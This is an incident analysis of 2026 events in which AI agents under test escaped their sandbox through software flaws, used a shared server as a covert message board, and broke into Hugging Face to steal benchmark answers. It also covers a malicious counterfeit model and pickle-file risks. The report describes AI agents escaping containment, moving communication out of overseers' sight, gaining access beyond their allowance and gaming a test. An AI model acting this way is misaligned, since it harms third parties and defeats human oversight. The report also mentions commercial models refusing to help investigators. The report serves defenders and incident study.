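| July 9 | Swapped a trusted image in the cache | Path confusion | None recorded |
| July 13 | Ran code and stole the signing key | Unsafe deserialization | None recorded |
| July 19 | Became administrators again | Key left in a readable cache | Alert, then shutdown |

The first date was added late. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, dates the first file to May 8. OpenAI presumably found the older file between the talk and the report.

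On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried a server-side request forgery (SSRF) attack on Artifactory, which failed, but it found that it could store a file there. Four days later, another agent lacked a file for its task and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, so runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through the server.

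On May 26, an agent got the SSRF to work. OpenAI describes this as giving access to any outside address, but its event table dates the first request to an "arbitrary destination" to June 4, so the agents may have been able to reach fewer addresses at first. By June 26, they were sharing the technique with each other on the message board.

That evening, the agents gained administrator rights through an old Artifactory function for renewing tokens. Artifactory identifies users by tokens signed with a secret key, and the server should reject a token that has been altered because its signature no longer matches. But when an agent submitted a forged token with an invalid signature, the renewal function returned a new one with administrator rights and a valid signature. noze suggests that such errors survive because developers test that valid signatures work but forget to test that invalid ones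 are rejected.

Thirteen minutes later, the agents had created their first administrator account. They then installed plugins, which are scripts that extend Artifactory and run with the server's permissions. The first confirmed command ran through a plugin on June 29.

The agents held these rights for about nine days. Their traffic overloaded the server late on July 4, and responders investigating the outage the next day found accounts, plugins and repositories that nobody at OpenAI had created. Earlier accounts of the talk disagreed about the date of the takeover. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) places it between July 4 and 6, which is when OpenAI discovered and cleaned up the break-in.

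### The rebuilt server lasted 47 hours

OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, after removing the agents' login from new runs, blocking the faulty token function and restricting the requests that agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. Tests resumed on July 7, and at 00:06 on July 8 an agent reached a public bug-tracking site. The agent had again made Artifactory send the request, through the part of the program that fetches files from other repositories.

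By that afternoon the agents also had a new message board. They could no longer use the old login, but the server let them create directories without logging in, and they wrote their messages in the directory names.

The rebuild had erased the old messages but not what the models had learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new board had been trained while the first board and the first route to the internet existed. Rebuilding a server removes malware or a stolen account, but it doesn't stop a model that learned in training to try that server when it gets stuck. Such a model will probably look for the next flaw.

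With internet access, the agents went on to break into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

### A poisoned image in the cache

On July 9, an agent also attacked the copies that Artifactory keeps for later requests. In this kind of attack, called cache poisoning, an attacker gets false content stored under a trusted name, and everyone who later requests that name receives it.

Artifactory must decide where to fetch each container image and what name to store it under. The agent wrote a request that the software interpreted differently for the two decisions. Artifactory fetched an image from an account the agents were using on an outside storage service, then stored it as the trusted image for CyberGym, another hacking benchmark.

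The agent's task was to break into a target container. If OpenAI's system had started or restarted that target after the swap, it could have run the agent's image, and the agent would have controlled the target without having to break in. OpenAI confirmed that the swap worked but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the agent's image.

At an ordinary company, this kind of attack could be worse than a poisoned public package. The public original stays clean, so outside researchers have nothing to find, and the company's servers fetch the false copy from a trusted source. A cooldown would probably not help, because the company has already used an image with that name for some time.

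Requesting an image by its digest helps because the digest changes when the contents do, so the requesting machine can refuse a swapped image. Commit hashes protected some of Trivy's users in the same way. In SC Media, Collin Hogue-Spears recommends pinning production systems to digests and having them check signatures too, so that safety no longer depends on the repository.

### Signing keys left in the cache

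On July 13, the agents got into Artifactory a second time, through unsafe deserialization. Deserialization turns stored data back into objects a program can use. If the data comes from an attacker, it can make the program run the attacker's code. The agents had Artifactory fetch a Ruby package they had prepared, and Artifactory processed the package's contents before it finished checking them.

They copied Artifactory's token-signing key and used it to make themselves an administrator token. Half an hour later, they had a full list of the server's users and permissions.

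A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token. An administrator can revoke a token or delete an account, but whoever has the key can make new tokens for as long as the server accepts signatures made with it. OpenAI hadn't noticed the theft, so it had no reason to replace the key. A copy had also been sent to a site outside the company's network.

On July 19, agents running a different internal model in a different test searched a part of the Artifactory cache that anyone could read without logging in. They found the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens, all left over from the earlier activity. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. Fixing the deserialization flaw in the meantime would not have stopped them unless OpenAI had also learned of the theft and replaced the key.

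Artifactory also gave the agents a way further into OpenAI's systems. From there, they gained administrator rights over a cluster, a group of machines that OpenAI manages together to run containers. In a separate run, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of an Artifactory container and take over the machine underneath. They also created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that could have let internet traffic into part of its internal systems. In the Black Hat talk, which Willison quotes, OpenAI's speakers explain that the agents exploited accounts with more permissions than necessary.

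OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Much of the damage listed in OpenAI's event table happened between those times. At 14:43, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including Artifactory's own master keys and credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They had full control of the machine running Artifactory at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. Five and a half hours is not slow for people investigating on a Sunday, but it was much too slow to prevent this damage.

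Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. OpenAI then took Artifactory out of the research container system.

### The shared login

Many of OpenAI's containers used the same Artifactory login. OpenAI calls it a reader credential in its event table, but the agents stored files with it, and JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes an upload credential. Artifactory's permission settings may explain the difference. JFrog's advisories mention a Deploy/Cache permission, which seems to cover both uploading files and caching newly fetched packages. An administrator might grant it so that containers can fetch new packages, without meaning to allow uploads.

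The message board therefore required only a login with write access at first, not a software flaw. Sharing the login between runs also made it harder for investigators to tell from the server logs which run did what.

Separate logins would not have prevented the takeover in June, though. JFrog describes a flaw that matches the takeover and says any user who isn't an administrator could exploit it, so an agent with its own login could have done so. But separate logins would have let OpenAI identify which run to stop.

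### Runs that were not really separate

OpenAI intended most agents to work alone. Their containers had no direct connection to each other, but they could all read from and write to one server. noze observes that rules that block network traffic don't block writes to a shared path, so only the permissions on that path still separate the agents.

Through the board, an agent in a July test could pick up a working method or a stolen credential that another had posted hours earlier. Otherwise, each agent would have had to find its own way out, and its discoveries would have been lost when its run ended. Agents found the key on July 19 in a similar way, through files left on a server that outlived the runs.

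JFrog puts the computing time behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours. Few attackers could pay for that, although the figure presumably includes a lot of ordinary training and testing. The message board allowed later work to build on earlier work.

### Alerts that came early enough

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many addresses to see which services answer, a typical sign of an intruder looking for the next machine. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of the models' ability to exploit software flaws, and recognised that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

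OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. Hacking tests set off hacking alarms, so this one may have looked routine. On June 27, the agents had been administrators for about a day, and the first confirmed command on the server came two days later. Stopping the test would have prevented the outage and probably most of the nine-day takeover. It would not have fixed the flaws that the agents used in July, but it might have led OpenAI to look for them.

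OpenAI also failed to connect the warnings. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They closed the faulty token function used in the break-in and let the tests resume. If they had known what others in the company saw in May and June, they would have had good reason to keep the agents away from Artifactory until they understood how agents kept getting out.

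Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats these as missed warnings, and OpenAI writes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also believes that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but people also received the June alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which addresses the June mistake more directly than another monitor does.

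### Access without a login

After July 6, agents in new runs no longer had the shared login, but much of what they did next didn't require one. They created the new message directories without logging in. On July 9, they got Artifactory to issue them one-year tokens for its anonymous user, but they failed to turn these into administrator tokens. The signing key they found on July 19 was in a part of the cache that anonymous users could read.

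Artifactory has a setting that lets people use a server without an account. It is unclear whether OpenAI had left this setting on or whether a flaw let the agents in. JFrog's advisories make both plausible. One advisory describes a flaw through which Artifactory could issue an anonymous token even when an administrator had turned off anonymous access. JFrog doesn't link this flaw to OpenAI.

JFrog had already fixed a critical cache-poisoning flaw in August 2024, when it advised customers who couldn't update to disable anonymous access or remove anonymous users' permission to write to the cache. Of the 25 flaws JFrog published on August 12, 2026, seven could be exploitable without logging in. Some are minor. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026) describes one, found by Khai Tran of OpenAI, that reveals the names and versions of private software releases. But another lets someone who hasn't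 logged in put untrusted packages into the cache.

### Eight flaws or nine

JFrog released Artifactory 7.161.15 on July 27, fixing nine flaws. According to noze, the official records credit OpenAI researchers with finding eight and Uri Katz of the security company Oligo with finding the ninth. Willison (2026) reports eight because it counts only those credited to OpenAI.

Three of the nine are SSRF flaws, and two let a user gain higher privileges. The others are an unsafe deserialization, a path error that let files land outside their intended folder, a way to write to protected internal data, and a leak of build secrets. JFrog rated all three SSRF flaws medium. That is reasonable for most customers, since their machines can reach the internet anyway. In a sealed network, the same flaw opens a way through the only barrier, so a team that patches by published rating would get to it late.

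JFrog published 13 flaws that day, but it had already fixed the other four in earlier versions. One of them seems to be the token flaw from June, judging by its description. Another is an SSRF flaw fixed in version 7.133.6. JFrog's *Artifactory 7.133.3 Self-Managed* (2026) dates that slightly older version to January 22, so the fix probably came out months before the agents' first success on May 26. If the agents used the SSRF flaw, an up-to-date server would have stopped them that day.

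This can't be settled without knowing which version of Artifactory OpenAI was running. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted that JFrog had not disclosed the version or which of the flaws the agents used. OpenAI's report later identified the flaw behind the poisoned image cache by its official number.

### Was OpenAI fully patched in two days?

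JFrog's chief technology officer, Yoav Landman, wrote on August 5 that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". This fits OpenAI's timeline only if the first event was the outage on July 4. The rebuilt server came online a little over a day after that outage, but more than nine days after the agents took over the server and 40 days after they first used it to reach the internet.

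The description "fully patched" is harder to defend. OpenAI says the July 6 measures removed a login, blocked functions and restricted requests. SC Media reports that OpenAI worked with JFrog to patch the flaws after the first takeover, so a fix for the token flaw may have been ready quickly. But the agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuild. They exploited the image-cache flaw on July 9, more than a month before JFrog published a fix, and the deserialization flaw on July 13, two weeks before JFrog's release.

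The July 27 release did not contain that last fix, although the agents had already used the flaw. Landman said a vendor that leaves a reported flaw unfixed for weeks is a gift to attackers. Neither company has said when OpenAI reported the image-cache flaw, so it is unknown how long JFrog took to fix it. For the minor flaw credited to Tran, JFrog reserved an official number on July 23 and published the fix on August 12. That suggests the fix took about three weeks, unless JFrog reserved the number before it knew which flaw the number would be for.

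Customers who installed 7.161.15 and thought they were finished had three more updates to come.

| JFrog's advisories | Flaws published | Fixed version in the 7.161 series |
|---|---|---|
| July 27 | 13 | 7.161.15 |
| August 12 | 25 | 7.161.16 |
| August 25 | 4 | 7.161.19 |
| August 28 | 1, rated critical | 7.161.20 |

The August 25 group included another SSRF flaw, this one rated high, that still affected 7.161.15 and 7.161.16. Anyone who could read a certain kind of repository could change the address it fetched from. In a sealed-off network like OpenAI's, this way out would have stayed open for four weeks after the July release.

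Attackers used the August 28 flaw against OpenInfra Europe. In the default configuration, it let someone without a login become an administrator. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on September 2. JFrog doesn't say who found it, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI's agents used it.

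In SC Media, Yasir Zahid of Secure.com warns administrators to check the exact version number, because a server updated in late August isn't necessarily safe. Hogue-Spears adds that anyone who ran a vulnerable version should revoke and reissue every administrator token. After a theft like the one on July 13, the server would also need a new signing key.

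## Hugging Face, July 2026: from an uploaded dataset to the production clusters

Once OpenAI's agents could send requests out through Artifactory, they looked for the answers to their test, ExploitGym. In each task, a model gets a program with a known flaw and has to produce a working attack on it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and from July 11 to 13, 2026, they broke into the company's production systems to get them.

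Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructs the attack mainly from logs the agents left behind. OpenAI published its own reconstruction a month later.

### A borrowed machine in the middle

The agents first needed a computer outside OpenAI to work from. On July 9, they found a public copy of the CyberGym benchmark that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that this copy compiled and ran any code a visitor submitted, without requiring a login. The agents used it to take full control of its container, but Modal's own platform was not compromised.

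This container had no private route into Hugging Face, but it could reach the public internet, so the agents used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from it while stopping the attack. Without those logs, the company would have seen only the actions that touched its own systems.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, contains 17,613 recovered actions, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. Not all of these actions took place inside Hugging Face. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 fall on the first two days, when the agents were setting up their base and looking around. Another 7,677 fall on July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds.

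### Why a hub opens strangers' files

A package registry can store and distribute a package without running it. A model hub does more with datasets, because people want to look at one before downloading several gigabytes. Hugging Face's servers have to open a dataset's file to show its first rows on request, let users search it and convert it to other formats. Kumari notes in *Decoded* that this processing is automatic for community-uploaded datasets, so a stranger's file can reach a production server within minutes.

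The programs that do the work, called workers, have to read many file formats. Each format has features the hub doesn't need to show a few rows, and an attacker can look for one that makes the worker do something else. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says such processing systems get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as plumbing.

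Hugging Face's workers also held credentials for other production systems. Much of the attack consisted of finding one credential and using it to reach the next.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents obtained | Where it was | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 09:41 | 14 user tokens | A public dataset | Uploads in other people's names |
| July 11, 04:38 | A worker's production credentials | The worker's environment variables | Private data and cloud storage |
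| July 11, by 17:58 | Temporary cloud credentials | The cloud's metadata service | The identity of the machine |
| July 11, 19:32 | A key to the code repositories | The cluster's stored secrets | Source code, on July 13 |
| July 11, 20:18 | A VPN key | The cluster's stored secrets | The company's internal network |
| July 11, 22:43 | A shared connector credential | The cluster's stored secrets | Administrator rights in several clusters |
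| July 12, 09:50 | Storage tokens they forged | Made with a stolen signing key | Private files |

### Fourteen tokens in a public dataset

The 14 tokens belonged to Hugging Face users and were in a public dataset on Hugging Face. An agent checked that they still worked and gave write access to the platform, then posted them on the agents' message board. Nobody has explained how the tokens got into the dataset. People often build datasets from web pages or program logs, which can contain credentials by accident.

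The tokens spared the agents the kind of sign-up process that slowed Mythos 5 on PyPI, but they were probably not essential, since anyone can open an account on the hub and upload a dataset. Hugging Face had issued the tokens and hosted the file that exposed them, so it was well placed to search for and cancel them.

OpenAI's agents had already used other people's tokens on the hub. On May 26 they found six exposed ones and used them to create a repository and set up a small relay program there. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes further activity that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found in September. From May 13, the agents had used two hijacked accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers.

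Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they had succeeded. OpenAI's August report mentions the May 13 token, but only as part of a search for a file that a task required. Wiedermann-Moeller believes catching the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. Catching it then would at least have given Hugging Face two months to check how its workers handled unusual files.

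### A dataset that returned the server's secrets

An agent tried to make a worker fetch data from an internal cloud address, but the loading software blocked the request because it accepted only approved web addresses.

The agent then tried to read files already on the worker. It used HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets in which one file can point to another for its contents, and made its dataset point to files on the worker. The list of approved addresses didn't apply because the worker wasn't fetching anything over the network.

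An agent uploaded the dataset at 04:35 UTC on July 11. Three minutes later, it requested the dataset's first rows from the hub and received the worker's environment variables, which included production credentials. None of the agent's code had run on the worker, so a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar programs would not have detected the leak.

At 05:04 an agent posted the credentials on the message board, and agents in other test runs began to use them. In one run, an agent used them to obtain a cloud storage credential without contacting Hugging Face directly. It had a public screenshot service load the data, then read the text from the image.

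### From reading files to running code on 41 workers

The first command ran on a worker at 16:07, eleven and a half hours after the first file read, and exploited a different flaw. Part of a dataset's configuration went through a template engine, a program that fills in placeholders in text. The engine also accepted code, so an agent could put code in a field meant for a number.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described both entry routes as code execution, but by July 27 the company had established that the first only read files. Isolating the code that a dataset runs would therefore not have stopped the first theft of credentials, but keeping the credentials out of the worker's environment would have.

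The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. They installed a small control program that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. Workers normally read from and write to the hub, so this traffic would have looked much like any other. The agents also used public paste sites and more than 100 single-use addresses at a service that records web requests. They never set up a server of their own, and if any one of these channels had been blocked, they could still have used the others.

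The agents' use of public storage also produced evidence from outside the two companies. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, examines files from two public repositories that the agents used. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The objects cover 8 hours and 36 minutes from the evening of July 11 and include four different control programs and stolen files with most of their contents intact.

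The files support the two companies' accounts of that evening, but they cover only a small part of the campaign. HiddenLayer could download the stolen material because it was public, so other people could have downloaded it too. That is a good reason to replace every credential the agents touched, even though OpenAI has since shut the agents down.

### What Kubernetes and cloud metadata credentials are

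Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs over a cluster of machines, called nodes. Each program runs in a pod, which is one container or a few that belong together. Programs have identities called service accounts, with tokens that determine what they may do in the cluster. Kubernetes also stores the programs' passwords and keys in objects called secrets. A cluster administrator can start a program on any node and read every secret.

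The cloud provider also issues temporary credentials to the machine itself, so that it can, for instance, read a storage area without a stored password. The machine gets them from the metadata service, an internal address that normally responds to any program on the machine. Unless an administrator blocks pods from reaching that address, a program meant to be confined to its own container can obtain the machine's credentials.

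### From one worker to several clusters

The agents requested the node's credentials from the metadata service and used them to log in to the cluster as that node. This alone gave them little access. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two OpenAI models involved, logged in this way and could read information about its own node and pod, but Kubernetes denied its request for the cluster's secrets.

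OpenAI's unreleased research model got further because a node can request tokens for the programs running on it, including the storage driver, which connects disks to pods. The driver's service account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule blocked pods with full access to the underlying machine. The agents created such a pod and took over the node. noze puts this at 19:53 UTC, less than four hours after the first command.

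OpenAI confirms that the agents had full control of at least one production node. Hatagale, working from Hugging Face's timeline, reports eleven nodes and says the pods replaced each other, so deleting a few would not have removed the agents.

The agents were able to reach other clusters because Hugging Face had misconfigured its access tool. Staff and programs use this tool to reach all the company's clusters through one entrance, and a connector in each cluster carries out their requests. Hugging Face had given connectors in several clusters the same credential and put it in the built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything. The credential was in a secret that held 136 keys, and anyone who read that secret in one cluster gained administrator rights in the others as well. Hatagale reports that the agents gained those rights in two clusters within a second.

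OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrator and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. noze dates the most important step, the use of the shared credential, to 22:43 UTC, about six and a half hours after the first command, but OpenAI places the theft of the credential nearer midnight. OpenAI's longer figure includes the early hours of July 12, when agents created pods in two more clusters.

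### The company VPN and four code repositories

Access to Hugging Face's source code required both a valid key and a connection from the company's own network, which staff reach through a VPN (an encrypted private network that runs over the internet). A thief with only one of these should have been kept out. But the cluster's secrets included both a key to the code repositories and a key for adding machines to the VPN, and the agents found them within 46 minutes of each other.

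They first joined a compromised node to the VPN. On the evening of July 12 they also connected their base on Modal to it, which gave that base access to the repositories as if it were a company machine. Shortly before 01:00 UTC on July 13, they downloaded four private repositories.

By then the agents had held the repository key for more than 29 hours. A team could have replaced the key in that time if it had known on Saturday night which secrets the agents had read.

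On July 13 the agents tested whether they could change the code. They opened a draft proposal in a private repository and got the repository's build pipeline to run a program that contacted an outside address. Someone closed the proposal without merging it, and nothing from it reached a release. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. The agents must have created a branch for this proposal, so the finding presumably refers to what was left afterwards.

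The agents also collected credentials for production databases, the company's internal messaging system and several cloud accounts, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They also found a signing key for identity tokens, like the one they took from Artifactory two days later. They forged a token with it and used that token to download a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's private storage.

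### What the agents read and what they left unchanged

Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only other customer records involved were technical data about searches on the dataset server. The agents also read the server's internal database but didn't write to it, and Hugging Face's network records rule out bulk copying.

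Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) gives a lower figure of three partial datasets, all from CyberGym. That figure comes from a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, with input from Hugging Face. The company's own count of five is more credible because it is based on the full reconstruction.

OpenAI's list is harder to match with either number. It includes a 16-megabyte private archive, ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models and a few rows from another private dataset, but does not name the datasets. All of this may fall within the five. The agents also copied some of the private rows and an encrypted version of the archive to public datasets, so they did more than "read" the data.

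Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the hub). Its published packages and container images matched their expected digests, which is strong evidence that nobody had altered them.

The agents did create datasets on the public part of the hub for their commands and stolen files. OpenAI also says they reused a public dataset repository to hold private data. They may have made that repository themselves. Hugging Face's finding therefore concerns content that other people had published.

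The damage was limited because the agents were looking for test answers and, according to Hatagale, sent destructive requests to the cloud provider only as dry runs, which show whether a request would succeed without carrying it out. The cloud accounts' permissions also blocked the real changes that the agents attempted there. It is unclear whether an attacker trying to poison popular models could have used the stolen signing key to produce tokens for changing stored files as well as reading them.

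### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security records and pick out the signals that deserve attention. In its July 16 notice, the company credits this system with connecting the separate signals and flagging the break-in.

Later accounts are less flattering. Hatagale writes that the system recognised the attack but gave the alert too low a priority to page the on-call team. noze instead blames a failure to connect the signals during the attack. Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's notice and its fix, which was to ensure that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

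The most active part of the attack fell on a weekend. The agents gained administrator rights on a Saturday night, and their last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after Hugging Face's staff had cut off their network access. In the nearly 40 hours between, they stole the source code, the 731-megabyte file and many of the credentials. Paging staff on Saturday evening could have prevented most of these thefts, but it would have been too late to protect the credentials that the workers exposed that morning.

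SANS, whose instructor helped write the industry group's review, adds that the early probing produced only signals that were individually too weak to prompt an investigation. It recommends planting fake credentials and systems because agents have trouble telling them from real ones.

### The commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent the material to leading commercial models, among which noze and Hatagale name Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked many of the requests because the material consisted of real attack code, and the safeguards could not tell a team investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

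Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Much of the work was decoding the agents' stored data, which they had split, compressed and scrambled. The key for unscrambling it was in their own logs. A simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so Hugging Face would have missed the rest if it had relied on that search to decide what to replace.

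The logs also contained a lot of misleading material. SANS describes agents' notes to themselves and benchmark code that looked like rootkits (malware that hides deep in an operating system). The investigators had to separate these from programs that had run on Hugging Face's machines.

The refusals soon became part of a policy debate over open AI models. Nvidia cited them when it launched an alliance to promote open models for defenders, and a letter to American policymakers warned against restricting open models early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but he rejected the letter's claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

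Hugging Face's experience shows that a defender needs a model that will do the work, but it doesn't settle that dispute. A provider could meet part of this need by approving investigators in advance. But the provider would still receive the stolen credentials, and a company that had not applied before the attack would lose time when speed mattered most. SANS therefore advises having a tested substitute model ready, and Hugging Face gives the same advice without objecting to safeguards on commercial models.

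### How the two companies found out it was one incident

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert about Artifactory on July 19.

On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had left on an outside storage service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, eight days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own.

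By then Hugging Face had closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It then replaced other credentials as a precaution and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept. It also blocked pods throughout the cluster from reaching the metadata service. The company reported the attack to the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

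Schneier on Security asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its main computer crime law, and compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove intent, because OpenAI had not told its agents to attack anyone.

### How ordinary were the techniques?

Several security specialists think little about the attack was new except the attacker. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* breaks it into seven steps and argues that none would have seemed unusual in a 2015 security test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Horatau's *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) calls the incident an operational failure, mainly because OpenAI let supposedly isolated agents share a server that had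 network access.

They are right about what happened after the first command ran on a worker. The known steps from there to the source code needed only accessible credentials and overly broad permissions, not an undiscovered flaw. Hugging Face describes its own weaknesses as ordinary, and the admission is more convincing because it could have blamed an exceptionally clever attacker instead.

This view fits the earlier steps less well. The agents got out of OpenAI's network through zero-days in Artifactory, which Akamai lists only as exploiting a permitted network path. They also found two ways into Hugging Face's dataset processing that its staff had missed. Template injection is an old flaw, but using a data format to get around a list of approved addresses took some ingenuity. Willison considers the attack very sophisticated, which seems fair for these steps.

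Help Net Security calls this the first publicly documented attack that an autonomous AI carried out from start to finish, but hackerbot-claw, which broke into Trivy's pipeline in February, may also have been an AI agent. The amount of trial and error distinguishes this attack more clearly. Only 56 of the 17,613 actions (0.3%) carried stolen data out, and most of the rest led nowhere. A human intruder avoids failed attempts because they take time and can set off alarms. The agents kept trying, and a credential that one of them found was soon available to all the others.

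Kubernetes blocked access to its secrets for the agent that held only a node's credentials, and the cloud accounts blocked changes that the agents had no permission to make. More attempts would not have helped there unless the agents had found another credential. Hugging Face's alerts, however, depended on a person noticing them in time, and on that Saturday the agents went from their first command to administrator rights in about six and a half hours.

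## Malicious models on public hubs: code that runs when a file is loaded

On May 7, 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in a repository on Hugging Face's trending list. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, imitated Privacy Filter, a model that masks personal information in text. OpenAI had released the real model in April, according to The Hacker News (2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on the list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it.

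A repository's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the account and the model. Nobody else can publish under OpenAI's account, but anyone can open an account with a plausible name and call a model "privacy-filter". Reserving the account name gives little protection here because a hurried user recognises the model's name and overlooks the account. The attacker also copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

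### What the counterfeit installed

The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. The attacker could therefore change the malware at any time without touching the repository. The attack worked only on Windows and failed without an error message on other systems.

On Windows, the malware requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore it and started an infostealer that collected screenshots, browser passwords and session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts and saved logins for file servers. The launcher deleted its own scheduled task, so someone checking the machine a few days later might find little. HiddenLayer advises wiping the machine and changing every password from another computer. The stolen cookies also have to be invalidated, because a thief may be able to use them to enter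 an account without a password or second confirmation.

HiddenLayer considers the download and like counts "almost certainly" inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Some real people choose names like these, but they are unlikely to make up 98.5% of the accounts that like a model. HiddenLayer doesn't explain how the trending list works, but automated likes and downloads are the most likely reason a new repository from an unknown account reached the top.

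The download count also looks implausible, at about 13,600 an hour. The most downloaded model listed in *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of popular repositories created over the previous year, is one of OpenAI's and gets about 10,000 an hour. The counterfeit's number of victims is unknown, and some of the real downloads must have gone to people who never ran the script or didn't use Windows.

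HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script under another account, which some of the suspected fake accounts followed. The repositories dated from April 24, almost two weeks earlier. One of the servers behind the counterfeit had also delivered malware linked to a campaign of lookalike npm packages, so the same people may be attacking both model hubs and package registries.

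### Pickle files and safetensors

The counterfeit needed its victims to start a script. If a model is stored as a pickle file, loading it can be enough.

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most are harmless, such as making a list and adding numbers to it. But one kind fetches a named function from a library on the user's machine, and another calls that function with values from the file. Ordinary model files also need both to rebuild their parts. An attacker can use them to fetch and call a function that runs system commands. The attacker's command then runs while the file is loading, with the permissions of the program that opened it, before the user has run the model.

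The safetensors format stores a model without any instructions for the loader to execute. The file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each of the model's blocks of numbers, and the rest is the numbers. The loader also rejects a file that the listed blocks don't fill exactly, as Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, so an attacker can't add a hidden program at the end.

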